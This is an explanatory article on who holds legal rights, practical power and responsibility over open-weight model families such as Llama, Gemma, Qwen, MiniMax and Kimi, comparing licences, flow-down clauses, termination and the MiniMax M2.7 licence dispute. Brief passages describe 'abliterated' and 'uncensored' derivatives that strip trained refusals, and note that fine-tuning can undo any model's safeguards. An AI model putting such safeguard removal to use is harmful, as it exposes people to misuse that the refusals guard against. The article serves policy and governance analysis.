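# Who holds final authority over openly released model families

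## What does a developer keep when it releases a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Google, Mistral and many smaller organisations publish models this way, mostly on Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files for free download. The developer, meaning the organisation that trained and first released the model, usually attaches a licence and often a list of forbidden uses. Other people then copy the model, train it further, shrink it, rename it and sell products that run on it. A model family consists of the developer's successive releases under one name and everyone else's modified versions of them. It is hard to say who has final authority over a family, because the developer sets the terms of use but other people have their own copies of the weights.

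### What a downloaded copy can do

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that a model's weights determine how it turns a prompt into a response. A large language model has billions of them. Someone with the weights file and freely available software can run the model on their own machine, without an internet connection or the developer's servers.

Running a model locally may require a large machine. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes and needs at least eleven Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $300,000 in total at early 2025 prices. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves the file size and lowers the cost to about $200,000. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal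 computer. Whoever runs a model locally gets the same version every day, can retrain it without asking permission, and works with little or no outside monitoring.

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. Customers' software sends requests to the model and gets replies through an API (application programming interface). Because every request goes to those servers, the developer can check who is asking, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer also sets the terms for retraining. OpenAI, for example, lets customers fine-tune its models, meaning train them a little further on their own examples, but the data must sit on OpenAI's servers and comply with its rules.

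The developer of a closed model can also withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can publish a better version of that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. Governments also have more control over closed models. In the summer of 2026 a brief ban cut off overseas access to Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Such a ban works by blocking access to the model's servers, so it wouldn't stop people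 abroad from running an open model they had already downloaded.

### One model, five hands

Suppose a company called Alder releases a language model with 30 billion weights. Its licence allows commercial use and modification but binds users to an acceptable use policy that forbids medical advice. A flow-down clause requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions.

1. Alder uploads the weights to a host, a platform such as Hugging Face. Alder and the host each hold a copy. Alder has accepted the host's terms of service, and nobody has yet accepted Alder's.
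2. A small software firm ticks a box to accept Alder's licence and downloads the file. It trains the model further on nursing textbooks, which changes the weights, and uploads the result under a new name. The firm is now a modifier and its version is a derivative. It holds both versions, and it has agreed to terms with Alder and with the host.
3. A volunteer downloads the firm's version and compresses it, rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4. The file shrinks from 60 gigabytes to about 15, small enough for a good home graphics card, and the volunteer uploads that too. If the firm copied Alder's licence into its upload, as the flow-down clause requires, the volunteer at least received the terms. If the firm forgot, the volunteer may not know that they exist.
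4. An inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access, downloads the compressed file. It may hold copies on hundreds of machines. Its customers accept the provider's terms, which contain Alder's restrictions only if the provider has written them in.
5. A deployer builds a health app that sends its users' questions to the provider. The deployer holds no weights at all. It has agreed to the provider's terms, the app's users have agreed to the deployer's, and most of those users will never hear of Alder.

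Alder has dealt directly with two of the others, the host and the software firm. If Alder deletes its own page the next morning, the health app keeps working. The inference provider could shut the app off in a minute, because the deployer reaches the model through the provider's API. So the power to cut people off still exists after a developer releases weights, but much of it passes to whoever runs the servers. Unlike a closed model's customer, the deployer can take the same file to another provider or buy hardware to run it.

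A modified copy of a released model can be downloaded far more often than the original. In late 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 1.38 million, nearly twelve times as many, for a compressed copy from a research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. The page also listed versions labelled "uncensored" and "abliterated", which means their makers have tried to remove the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reported in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* that nearly 60% of models labelled "open" carry no licence, so they have no terms to pass along to later versions.

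### The size of the ecosystem

That Hugging Face page showed a count of 3,192,960 models. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced Nvidia's agreement to buy the site, reported that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used it. A year earlier, the site had 13 million users and a little over 2 million models, according to Hugging Face (2026). These figures cover only Hugging Face, so they exclude private copies and models hosted only on other platforms, such as Civitai or China's ModelScope.

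According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of the 3 million models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories (the site's name for a model's page and files) account for 99.2% of all downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) focuses on about 1,500 mainline models that the rest of the ecosystem builds on. A few developers' decisions about licences and releases therefore affect a very large share of actual use.

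Alibaba's Qwen is the biggest family. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 added daily. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), put the total above 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's own figure, which Rai reports, is more than 300,000. Hugging Face can count only what is on its own site, which may explain part of the gap, but either number is far more than a legal department could review one by one. Many derivatives are also based on other derivatives. The third-largest source of them, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train builds of other developers' models. In September 2026, about one in seven new repositories came from software that identified itself as an AI agent.

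### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call all of these models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, reserves the term for systems that come with the necessary code, data and parameters (another word for weights) under legal terms it approves. To meet the data requirement, the developer does not have to release the full training set, but must describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (InfoQ, 2024).

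Very few well-known models qualify. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. A standard open-source licence sets out what people may do with the files they receive, but it doesn't give them the files the developer kept back. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but as the Initiative points out in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, that alone does not make them open-source AI.

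### The developer's remaining levers

After release, a developer such as Alder may still have six ways to influence what others do.

- The licence sets the conditions for copying, changing and passing on the model, and gives the developer grounds for a legal complaint against people who break them.
- The acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, although the developer has no central view of how people use their copies.
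- Gating makes people identify themselves or accept terms before the host lets them download, which gives the developer a record of the first recipients but not of anyone they share the file with.
- The developer can ask a host to remove a copy or a derivative, which closes one source and leaves existing downloads alone.
- The name still belongs to the developer if it holds the trademark, so it can object when someone sells a derivative under its brand.
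- Future versions remain the developer's to release, to keep closed or to publish under stricter terms.

A developer can withhold the next version without anyone's help, while the other five levers depend on a court, a host or an honest user. Nobel and colleagues think this lever is very strong. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because weights without the training data allow only tinkering, and that Meta therefore has a monopoly on Llama's successors. In ordinary open-source software, a dissatisfied group can "fork" a project by taking the source code and developing it in a new direction. Nobel and colleagues hold that open weights do not permit this.

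The argument is right about rebuilding a model from scratch, but not everything else is tinkering. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can carry much of a model's behaviour into a different network without the original data. Rivals with their own data don't need Meta's to compete with Llama. Meta can mainly withhold the next model called Llama, made the way Meta makes them. That matters a good deal to a company that has built its products around Llama, but much less to one that can switch to Qwen.

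A developer also keeps influence through what it put into the training data and what it trained the model to refuse. Every derivative starts from those choices, and most people who download a model have neither the skill nor a reason to change them. This influence is weak against a determined user, though. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Filters that run alongside the model are even easier to avoid, because the user can leave them switched off.

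### Three senses of authority

"Authority" over a model can mean a legal right, practical power or responsibility. A legal right lets its holder decide, under a contract, copyright or a statute, what others may do with the model. Practical power is the ability to put a decision into effect, such as by stopping a copy from running or changing an app. Responsibility means having to answer for the result, in court or in public. These meanings are easy to confuse. For example, a company that points to its use policy after a scandal is presenting a legal right as if it were practical power.

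With a closed model, one company usually holds all three. In Alder's chain, they are split among several parties. Suppose the health app tells a user to take a dangerous dose. Alder's policy forbids medical advice, so Alder may have a right to complain. But the software firm is the only party down the chain certain to have accepted Alder's licence, and whether Alder has any claim on the deployer depends on what kind of legal control over weights is possible. A late draft of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* takes no position on whether anyone can legally control parameters once they are public. The inference provider can stop the app today, but it may never have promised anyone that it would enforce Alder's policy. As for responsibility, the injured user could blame the deployer that sold the advice, the provider that ran the model, the volunteer whose rounding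 may have made it less accurate, the firm that trained it on nursing textbooks, or Alder. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains like this, which often span several countries, make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

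## What do the licences allow, forbid and reserve?

A developer's legal rights over other people's copies depend on the terms it published with the weights. Those terms may be a page of permissions, or a contract with a use policy, a revenue limit and a duty to delete copies. Each release has its own terms, so Google's newest open models, for instance, have quite different conditions from its older ones.

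### Permissive licences

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences that programmers used for years before anyone applied them to a model. Both let people use, change and sell the work. MIT requires anyone who passes on a copy to keep the copyright notice and the permission text. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed, and it grants a patent licence that users lose if they sue claiming that the work infringes a patent. Neither lists forbidden uses or sets a size limit.

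OpenAI's gpt-oss models come close to this. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) offers them under Apache 2.0 together with a usage policy, and OpenAI describes the Apache permissions as subject to that policy. The *Usage Policy* is two sentences long and requires only that users comply with all applicable law. Users have to do that anyway, so the policy adds little, except that a crime committed with the model also breaks a commitment to OpenAI. Someone who gets the model from a third party with only the Apache text attached may never see the policy.

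### Forbidden uses

The OpenRAIL licences (RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licence) spread in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They let people copy, modify and sell a model but forbid certain uses. The forbidden uses in Stable Diffusion's version, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, include exploiting children, harassing people and giving medical advice.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes the separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* part of the contract. Much of the policy covers conduct that is already illegal, such as terrorism and fraud, but it also bans some lawful uses, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing a city's grid. The policy forbids this even if the government has certified the company as an infrastructure operator, though the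 company may use Llama for unrelated work. In medicine, Meta bans only "unauthorized or unlicensed practice", so a hospital's doctors can use Llama 4 for work that OpenRAIL's broader ban would rule out.

These lists protect safety as far as people obey them. They also protect the developer's reputation if a user causes a scandal.

Some clauses protect the model's own safeguards. Meta's policy forbids people to "intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures, which rules out "abliterated" versions of Llama 4. Nvidia's Open Model License, last modified in October 2025, has a harsher penalty. A user who bypasses, disables or weakens a safety guardrail automatically loses all rights unless they add a substantially similar one suited to their use. Nvidia's April 2025 version lacked that exception, so even a bank that replaced the built-in filter with a better one would have lost its licence.

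Under the October version of Nvidia's licence, a firm that modifies a model could still breach the guardrail clause by accident. If a model's trained refusals count as a guardrail, training it on nursing textbooks might weaken them, and Nvidia's clause, unlike Meta's, does not require intent.

### Training other models

In 2023 some developers tried to stop people using their models to build competitors. Meta's Llama 2 licence (2023) banned using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, and Nvidia (2023) had the same rule for its foundation models. Without such a rule, a rival could train a competing model on a million answers generated by Llama 2, so the clause mainly protected revenue.

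With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other large language models. Under the Llama 4 licence, anyone who uses Llama's outputs to train a model and then distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama", even if that model contains none of Llama's weights.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. Google claims no rights in the models' outputs. But if someone distils Gemma by training another model on those outputs so that it performs similarly, the terms treat the new model as a derivative, and all of Gemma's use restrictions apply to it. The terms don't specify how similar the performance must be.

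### Names and notices

Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product that contains it, must prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface or document. According to Meta's FAQ, the notice can go in the first few sentences of an "about" page, but not in a footnote on the last page of a four-page article. Meta lets people use the Llama trademark only as needed to follow the naming rule. Nvidia requires a similar line, "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos", only for its Cosmos models.

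These clauses protect the developer's reputation and give it free advertising. They also help downstream users, who can tell from the name or the notice that a model has terms they should look up.

### Size, revenue and territory

Llama 4's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly active users to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. The count covers users of all products from the company and its affiliates, including products that don't use Llama. It is taken only for the calendar month before Llama 4's release on April 5, 2025. Meta can therefore withhold Llama 4 from its largest rivals at the time of release, but a company that had 600 million users then and has 800 million now needs no separate licence.

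MiniMax's *Non-Commercial License* (2026), which covers the Chinese company's M2.7 model, requires prior written authorisation for any commercial use, however small. It defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", yet it also lists self-hosted coding and the development of applications among the free personal uses. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *license*, a user asked whether writing a commercial application with the model's help needs permission. The licence supports either answer, because a freelancer's coding looks like a permitted personal use even if selling the result looks like commercial advantage.

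Meta also restricts use by location. The Llama 4 licence grants worldwide rights, but the use policy withholds them for any multimodal model (one that handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images) from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion covers the whole release, since both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, accept images as well as text (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026).

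The exclusion depends on who holds the licence rather than where people use the model. A start-up in Paris can't fine-tune Llama 4, but it can buy a chatbot that a Texas company built on the model, because the policy exempts end users of a product. Meta's FAQ also lets the Texas company have developers in its own Berlin office work on the model. If that office were a separate German subsidiary, it could not do so. The clause looks more like a way to limit legal exposure in Europe than a way to keep Europeans safe, since Meta lets them use the finished products, but neither the policy nor the FAQ gives a reason.

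### Passing the terms on

Google's older Gemma terms and OpenRAIL have the strictest flow-down clauses of these licences. Anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their agreement with the recipient. They must also tell the recipient about the restrictions and give them a copy of Google's terms. Offering the model through an API or a website counts as distribution. If Alder had used this wording, the inference provider would have to put the ban on medical advice into its customers' contracts, and the health app would have to put it into its users' terms.

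Meta requires less of redistributors, who must include a copy of the licence and a short notice file. The licence also states that anyone who uses the model has agreed to it, though a court might not accept that.

Flow-down clauses stop people from loosening a licence's terms. Permissive licences have no such clause, and they also let people tighten the terms. For example, MiniMax built its Music 3 model by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had released under Apache 2.0. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* explains that the Apache licence covers only the Qwen base. Music 3 itself is under a MiniMax licence, which requires companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to get authorisation for commercial use.

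The terms can also depend on where a user gets the model. Databricks, which sells access to Moonshot AI's Kimi models, forbids its customers from using them or their outputs to build competing AI systems. Moonshot's public licences for Kimi K2 and K3 have no such rule.

### Ending the licence and restricting use

If a user breaks the Llama 4 licence, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then stop using the Llama materials and delete them. Google's Gemma terms extend this duty to derivatives. If Google terminated the licence of a company that had spent a year building products on a fine-tuned Gemma, the company would have to delete the fine-tuned version and any distilled model that counts as a derivative.

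Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. Stable Diffusion's OpenRAIL licence has almost the same phrase. Google could use this right where it runs the servers itself, or where a host or inference provider agrees to act for it. Elsewhere it has the legal right but not the practical power, and it is hard to see what restricting use "remotely" could mean for a model running on someone's own computer.

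Other clauses limit the developer's legal exposure. If a newspaper that uses Llama 4 sues Meta, alleging that the model's outputs infringe its copyright, the newspaper's licence ends on the day it files the claim. Nvidia has a similar clause for copyright and patent suits. Both companies also require users to indemnify them, or cover the cost, if a third party brings a claim over how the user used or distributed the model. All of these licences disclaim any warranty that the model works.

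### The terms side by side

The table gives the terms in force in late 2026. Meta's August 2026 edit to the Llama 3 licence changed only web addresses, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google last modified the older Gemma terms on April 1, 2026. The Nvidia row describes the October 2025 licence, which Nvidia no longer uses for its newest models.

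| Licence and models | Forbidden uses | Commercial and territorial limits | Duties when passing on or selling | Termination and reserved rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 plus usage policy: OpenAI's gpt-oss | Breaking the law | None | Keep notices, include the licence, mark changed files | Patent licence ends if the user sues over patents in the model |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (2022): early Stable Diffusion | A list, including medical advice | None | Bind recipients to the same list | Right to restrict use remotely |
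| Gemma Terms of Use: Google's models before Gemma 4 | Separate policy, which Google may update | None | Bind recipients to the restrictions, including API customers | Termination for breach; delete the model and derivatives; right to restrict use remotely |
| Llama 4 licence: Meta's Scout and Maverick | Separate policy, including military use and critical infrastructure | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users at release; no EU licensees | Include the licence; "Built with Llama"; "Llama" in names of models trained with it | Termination for breach; delete the model |
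| Open Model License (October 2025): Nvidia's models released under it | Weakening guardrails without a similar replacement; breaching Nvidia's ethics terms | None | Include the licence and a notice | Automatic termination over guardrails; Nvidia may update terms to comply with the law |
| Non-Commercial License: MiniMax M2.7 | A short list, including any military purpose | All commercial use needs written permission | Keep the notice; "Built with MiniMax M2.7" if commercial | No termination clause |
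| Kimi K3 License: Moonshot AI's K3 | Breaking the law | Larger companies that sell model access need an agreement | Keep the notice; show "Kimi K3" in very large products | No termination clause |

### From use restrictions to revenue

Since 2025 the large American developers have moved towards permissive licences. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a list of what he calls "janky" model licences, argued in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability now that the model had serious competition. By July, he noted, Qwen's new models were all under Apache 2.0 and those of the Chinese developer Z.ai were under MIT. OpenAI chose Apache for gpt-oss in August.

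On April 2, 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma models with that licence. Google promised in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", and in another announcement it attributed the change to user feedback. Google therefore gave up the flow-down clause, the deletion duty and the right to restrict use remotely for Gemma 4. The older terms still matter because people had already made more than 100,000 variants from the earlier models.

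The same day, Nvidia (2026) released a new agreement that is irrevocable except under a litigation clause and omits the guardrail and ethics terms. According to Nvidia's *LLM Info*, the company has since adopted OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, for Nemotron 3 Ultra and all the Nemotron 3.5 models, while Nemotron 3 Nano and Super keep their original licence.

Meta followed in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists it under Apache 2.0, which has no user threshold and no European exclusion. Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology organisation OpenUK, called it "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective", and added that Meta had kept back the training data and code (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

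Some smaller developers have instead added commercial restrictions. In December 2025 the French company Mistral released a coding model, Devstral 2, under a modified MIT licence that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The exclusion also covers others' derivatives of the model. Mistral released the smaller version under the standard Apache 2.0 licence. In 2026 MiniMax banned unauthorised commercial use of M2.7. For its next model, M3, it required permission only from companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue and a one-time notice from those below that, according to SemiAnalysis. Moonshot's K3 licence came in July.

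One explanation is how these companies earn their money. Google, Meta and Nvidia make most of theirs from advertising, cloud services or chips, and a popular open model can help those businesses. Moonshot sells access to its models, so another company that downloads Kimi and sells access too may take some of its customers. The newsletter Interconnected makes this argument and adds that Moonshot doesn't have enough computers to serve everyone itself. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out, so it needs other providers and wants a share of what they earn. The explanation doesn't fit every Chinese laboratory. Z.ai also sells access to its models, but Nvidia's catalogue page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3 Flash* lists an MIT licence.

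### Kimi K2 and K3 compared

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, adds one paragraph to the MIT licence. If a commercial product or service that uses the model has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its interface must prominently display "Kimi K2". Moonshot used the same clause for K2.5, with the name changed.

Moonshot AI's K3 licence keeps the display rule and adds a condition for companies that run a "Model as a Service" business. Moonshot defines this as giving third parties access to run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Neither rule applies to purely internal use, or to use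 through Moonshot's own products or its certified inference partners. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot no longer calls the licence a modified MIT and consistently describes the model as "open weight", not "open source". This comparison covers the K2 and K3 licences, although Moonshot has since released the weights of a newer model, K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

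Suppose a hospital runs Kimi internally to summarise patient records, and only staff read the summaries. The K3 licence exempts internal use, so the hospital would not have to pay Moonshot, sign an agreement with it or display the model's name. K3 does make obeying the law, including medical privacy law, a condition of the licence. The K2 licence has no exemption for internal use. A private hospital that takes in $50 million a month from patients might count as a commercial service above the K2 threshold, and would then have to show "Kimi K2" on the staff's screens. Neither licence would require a small clinic to pay Moonshot, sign an agreement or display the model's name.

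The K3 exemption ends when the model's outputs become available to third parties, and this would seem to include a patient taking home a discharge letter that Kimi drafted. The hospital still wouldn't need an agreement, because patients don't get control over the model, but a large private hospital could come under the display rule again.

Under K2's licence, an inference provider that earns $25 million a year and has fewer than 100 million users only has to keep the copyright notice. Its revenue averages about $2.1 million a month, far below the $20 million a month that triggers the display rule. Under K3's licence, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling access, because its customers control what they send to the model and its yearly revenue is above $20 million.

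The K3 test counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, so the provider would need an agreement even if only $250,000 of its $25 million came from Kimi. The licence doesn't set a price for the agreement or oblige Moonshot to offer one. A provider that earned $18 million could sell the same service without an agreement. A company that only relays requests to models hosted by others wouldn't need one either, because Moonshot's definition excludes relaying.

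A coding product that earns $30 million a month is above the K2 threshold, so it must display "Kimi K2" on its interface. The 2026 dispute over the coding tool Cursor concerned this kind of requirement. Under K3, the company must display "Kimi K3" if it runs the weights on its own servers, but not if it buys access from a certified partner. It probably doesn't need an agreement, although it earns $360 million a year, because K3 exempts end-user products in which the model works only inside particular features.

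If the coding company or one of its affiliates also sold developers direct API access to language models, that would count as a Model as a Service business. The coding company would then need Moonshot's agreement for any commercial use of K3, including in its coding product.

K3's agreement clause protects Moonshot's revenue from companies that resell access, and the display rule protects its name. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, most at Moonshot's own prices.

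The agreements also create a legal risk that K2's licence mostly avoided. An American provider could download K2 and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, has argued that courts might not let the US government prohibit this, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. The government can more easily regulate a signed contract with a Chinese company. The Commerce Department has a rule for blocking risky technology transactions with foreign adversaries, and if the government sanctioned Moonshot, American providers could not lawfully keep doing business with it.

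## Can a developer change the terms or end a model family after release?

Suppose that six months after release, Alder wants to ban commercial use. It could notify everyone who has the model that their permission has changed. It could put a new licence on its official page, so that only new downloaders have to accept the ban. Or it could leave the old model's licence as it is and publish Alder 2 under stricter terms. People call all three "changing the licence", which confuses disputes. A notice to existing users has no legal effect unless the old licence lets Alder cancel or alter permissions it has already given. But Alder doesn't have to offer new downloaders the same terms, or release Alder 2 at all.

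### Copies people already have

Apache 2.0 protects the user best. Its copyright grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and each recipient gets it directly from the people who contributed to the work. If Google deleted Gemma 4 from every official page, someone who got a copy from a colleague next year would still have Google's permission to use it. A user who removes the required notices goes beyond what the licence permits, but Google can't end the licence just because its business plans have changed.

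The MIT licence doesn't say how long the permission lasts or whether the developer can withdraw it. A developer could argue that it can withdraw a free permission at any time. A user who had kept the notices and built a product on the model would reply that the developer can't invite people to rely on a permission and then withdraw it, an argument American lawyers call estoppel. The user seems to have the better case, but the MIT licence has no clause like Apache's to support it.

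Licences that developers write themselves often allow termination, usually for a breach. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), like the Llama 4 licence, can end only because of a breach or an intellectual-property claim, so losing interest in Llama would not entitle Meta to cancel a compliant company's licence. Under the agreement, users own their modifications, but a user whose licence ended would have to stop using the Llama weights that those modifications build on.

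Some developers can change what counts as a breach. Google may update the use policy for its older Gemma models, so a use that was once allowed could become a violation. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence incorporates its use policy through a web link and has no clause about later edits. If Meta rewrote that page, it could argue that the link refers to the current text, and a user could argue that they agreed to the text they saw. A careful company would save dated copies of the licence and the use policy.

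Fear of termination can limit a model's distribution even if the developer never terminates a licence. On June 12, 2024, Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which were free for non-commercial use but required a paid licence for commercial creators. Within about a week, Civitai, a host that specialises in image models, suspended all models based on it because it feared that the licence gave Stability too much power over derivatives. A creator whose licence ended might have had to destroy fine-tuned models that took weeks to make, and Stability's claims might have extended to other models trained on Stable Diffusion 3 images.

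On July 5 Stability replaced the licence with one that made commercial use free for individuals and companies with less than $1 million in yearly revenue. Stability also said that it wouldn't ask people who followed the terms to delete their images or fine-tuned models, even if it later changed its mind about the licence, but it kept the right to terminate for breach. Civitai lifted the suspension. It couldn't force Stability to change the licence, but Stability, as the developer of an image model, needed the creators who use Civitai.

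### New terms on the official page

When a developer replaces the licence on its official page, new users have to accept the new terms, but earlier copies can keep circulating with the old ones.

MiniMax changed the licence for M2 after releasing it. The model came out in October 2025 under the MIT licence, according to CIW News' *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026). *Update LICENSE*, a later change to the model's Hugging Face page by rogeryoungh, replaced the label "mit" with "modified-mit" and added a link to a licence file on GitHub. In *YES!!*, a user named CyborgPaloma congratulated MiniMax on choosing MIT, then later complained that it had switched "after the fact without saying anything".

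MiniMax could change its own page but had no way to change ModelCloud's, where a converted copy of M2 still has the MIT label. The MIT license grants permission to "any person obtaining a copy" and lets them pass the work on, so people who got M2 under that license have a good argument that they can keep using and sharing it on those terms.

### The MiniMax M2.7 dispute

The argument over M2.7 was louder, partly because people disagreed about what had happened. MiniMax launched the model on March 18, 2026, without releasing its weights. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) dates the Hugging Face release to April 11. Some users believed that MiniMax had published the weights under a less restrictive licence and then imposed a non-commercial one.

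The repository's commit history, its public log of saved changes, suggests a different order of events. In the Hugging Face discussion titled *license*, a user linked to a commit containing what they called much more reasonable terms, which they said dated from six hours before the public release. A poster in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, also found an earlier licence in the history and thought MiniMax had replaced it "seemingly mere moments before release".

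The earlier terms seem to have been in two files, LICENSE-CODE and LICENSE-MODEL. AboutCode's licence database entry *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* preserves the first, from an earlier commit in the model's GitHub repository. It is the MIT text plus a requirement to display "MiniMax M2.7" in commercial products. Its filename suggests that it covered the code and not the weights. A second user in the *license* discussion noted that LICENSE-MODEL never seemed to have taken effect, because the repository now contained only the non-commercial licence.

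MiniMax did change the terms after release as well, but in the users' favour. The licence that someone pasted into the discussion has four numbered clauses. The version in AboutCode's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* has a fifth, which lists the free personal and academic uses. Old Zhang's AI Learning's *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a blog post, reports that MiniMax added the clause after users complained. The most likely order of events is therefore:

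1. On March 18, MiniMax launches M2.7 as a closed model.
2. Before the weights become public, MiniMax prepares a repository with milder terms.
3. Hours before the release, it replaces them with the non-commercial licence.
4. On April 11, it publishes the weights.
5. After complaints, it stops calling the licence a "modified MIT" and adds the clause on free uses.

If that order is right, no public download of M2.7's weights came with the milder terms. A file that a company replaces before it publishes the weights looks more like a draft than an offer, though a user could still point to the old text in the history.

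Several copies of M2.7 nevertheless appear to carry milder terms. *MiniMax-M2.7*, Goldkoron's page for a compressed version, labels the licence "modified-mit" but links to MiniMax's own file, which is now the non-commercial licence. Youssofal, in *MiniMax M2.7 GGUF*, warns that other repositories list the wrong licence. Nvidia's page also lists "Modified MIT License". The mistake is understandable, because MiniMax first used that name itself. A company that read only the label could build a commercial product on M2.7 without realising that it needed permission.

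MiniMax's Ryan Lee joined the discussion and wrote that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that this licence was the best outcome available. Lee added that MiniMax was tired of providers running badly compressed versions under its name, which left customers thinking the model was poor. Users replied that MiniMax could protect its name with its trademark and leave the rest of the licence open.

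Lee also assured people that personal use was "completely free, no strings attached". Another user fairly objected that one employee might not have the authority to interpret the licence, and that its wording banned many personal uses. The fifth clause largely resolved this, because a company can't easily deny a permission it has written into the licence, while people can dispute whether an employee in a discussion thread was speaking for the company.

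### Different terms for the next version

A developer can set different terms for its next model without altering anyone's existing rights. Google loosened its terms this way when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and left the earlier Gemma models under their old licence.

Google could extend Apache to its older models, because a copyright holder can always offer a second, more generous licence for the same work. In another discussion on M2.7's page, a user asked MiniMax to apply the looser licence of its next model, M3, to M2.7. Users have a harder time reversing a change to stricter terms. A move to Apache is also hard for the developer to reverse. Google can publish Gemma 5 under any licence it likes, or keep it closed, but it can't undo Gemma 4's release under Apache.

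A commenter in the same discussion argued that Google switched because Gemma 3's "terrible license" had left it with far less attention than its quality deserved. Google mentioned only user feedback. The commenter offered no figures, but the explanation is plausible, since by then developers could choose good models with fewer conditions from Qwen and others.

CIW News pointed out in the spring of 2026 that companies running MiniMax's M2 or M2.5 on their own machines could use M2.7 only through an API. Their older models still worked, but for 24 days they couldn't host M2.7 themselves.

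### What became of Llama

Meta has neither withdrawn Llama nor continued it. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and was "widely panned as a dud", Fortune (2026) reported. Meta's next model, a year later, was the closed Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it "a clean break" from Llama, and Digital Today said that Meta had built it from scratch with a different architecture and data pipelines.

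When asked whether Llama development had ended, a Meta spokesperson told VentureBeat, "Our current Llama models will continue to be available as open source" (quoted by WaveSpeed). The reply covers only existing models, not a possible Llama 5.

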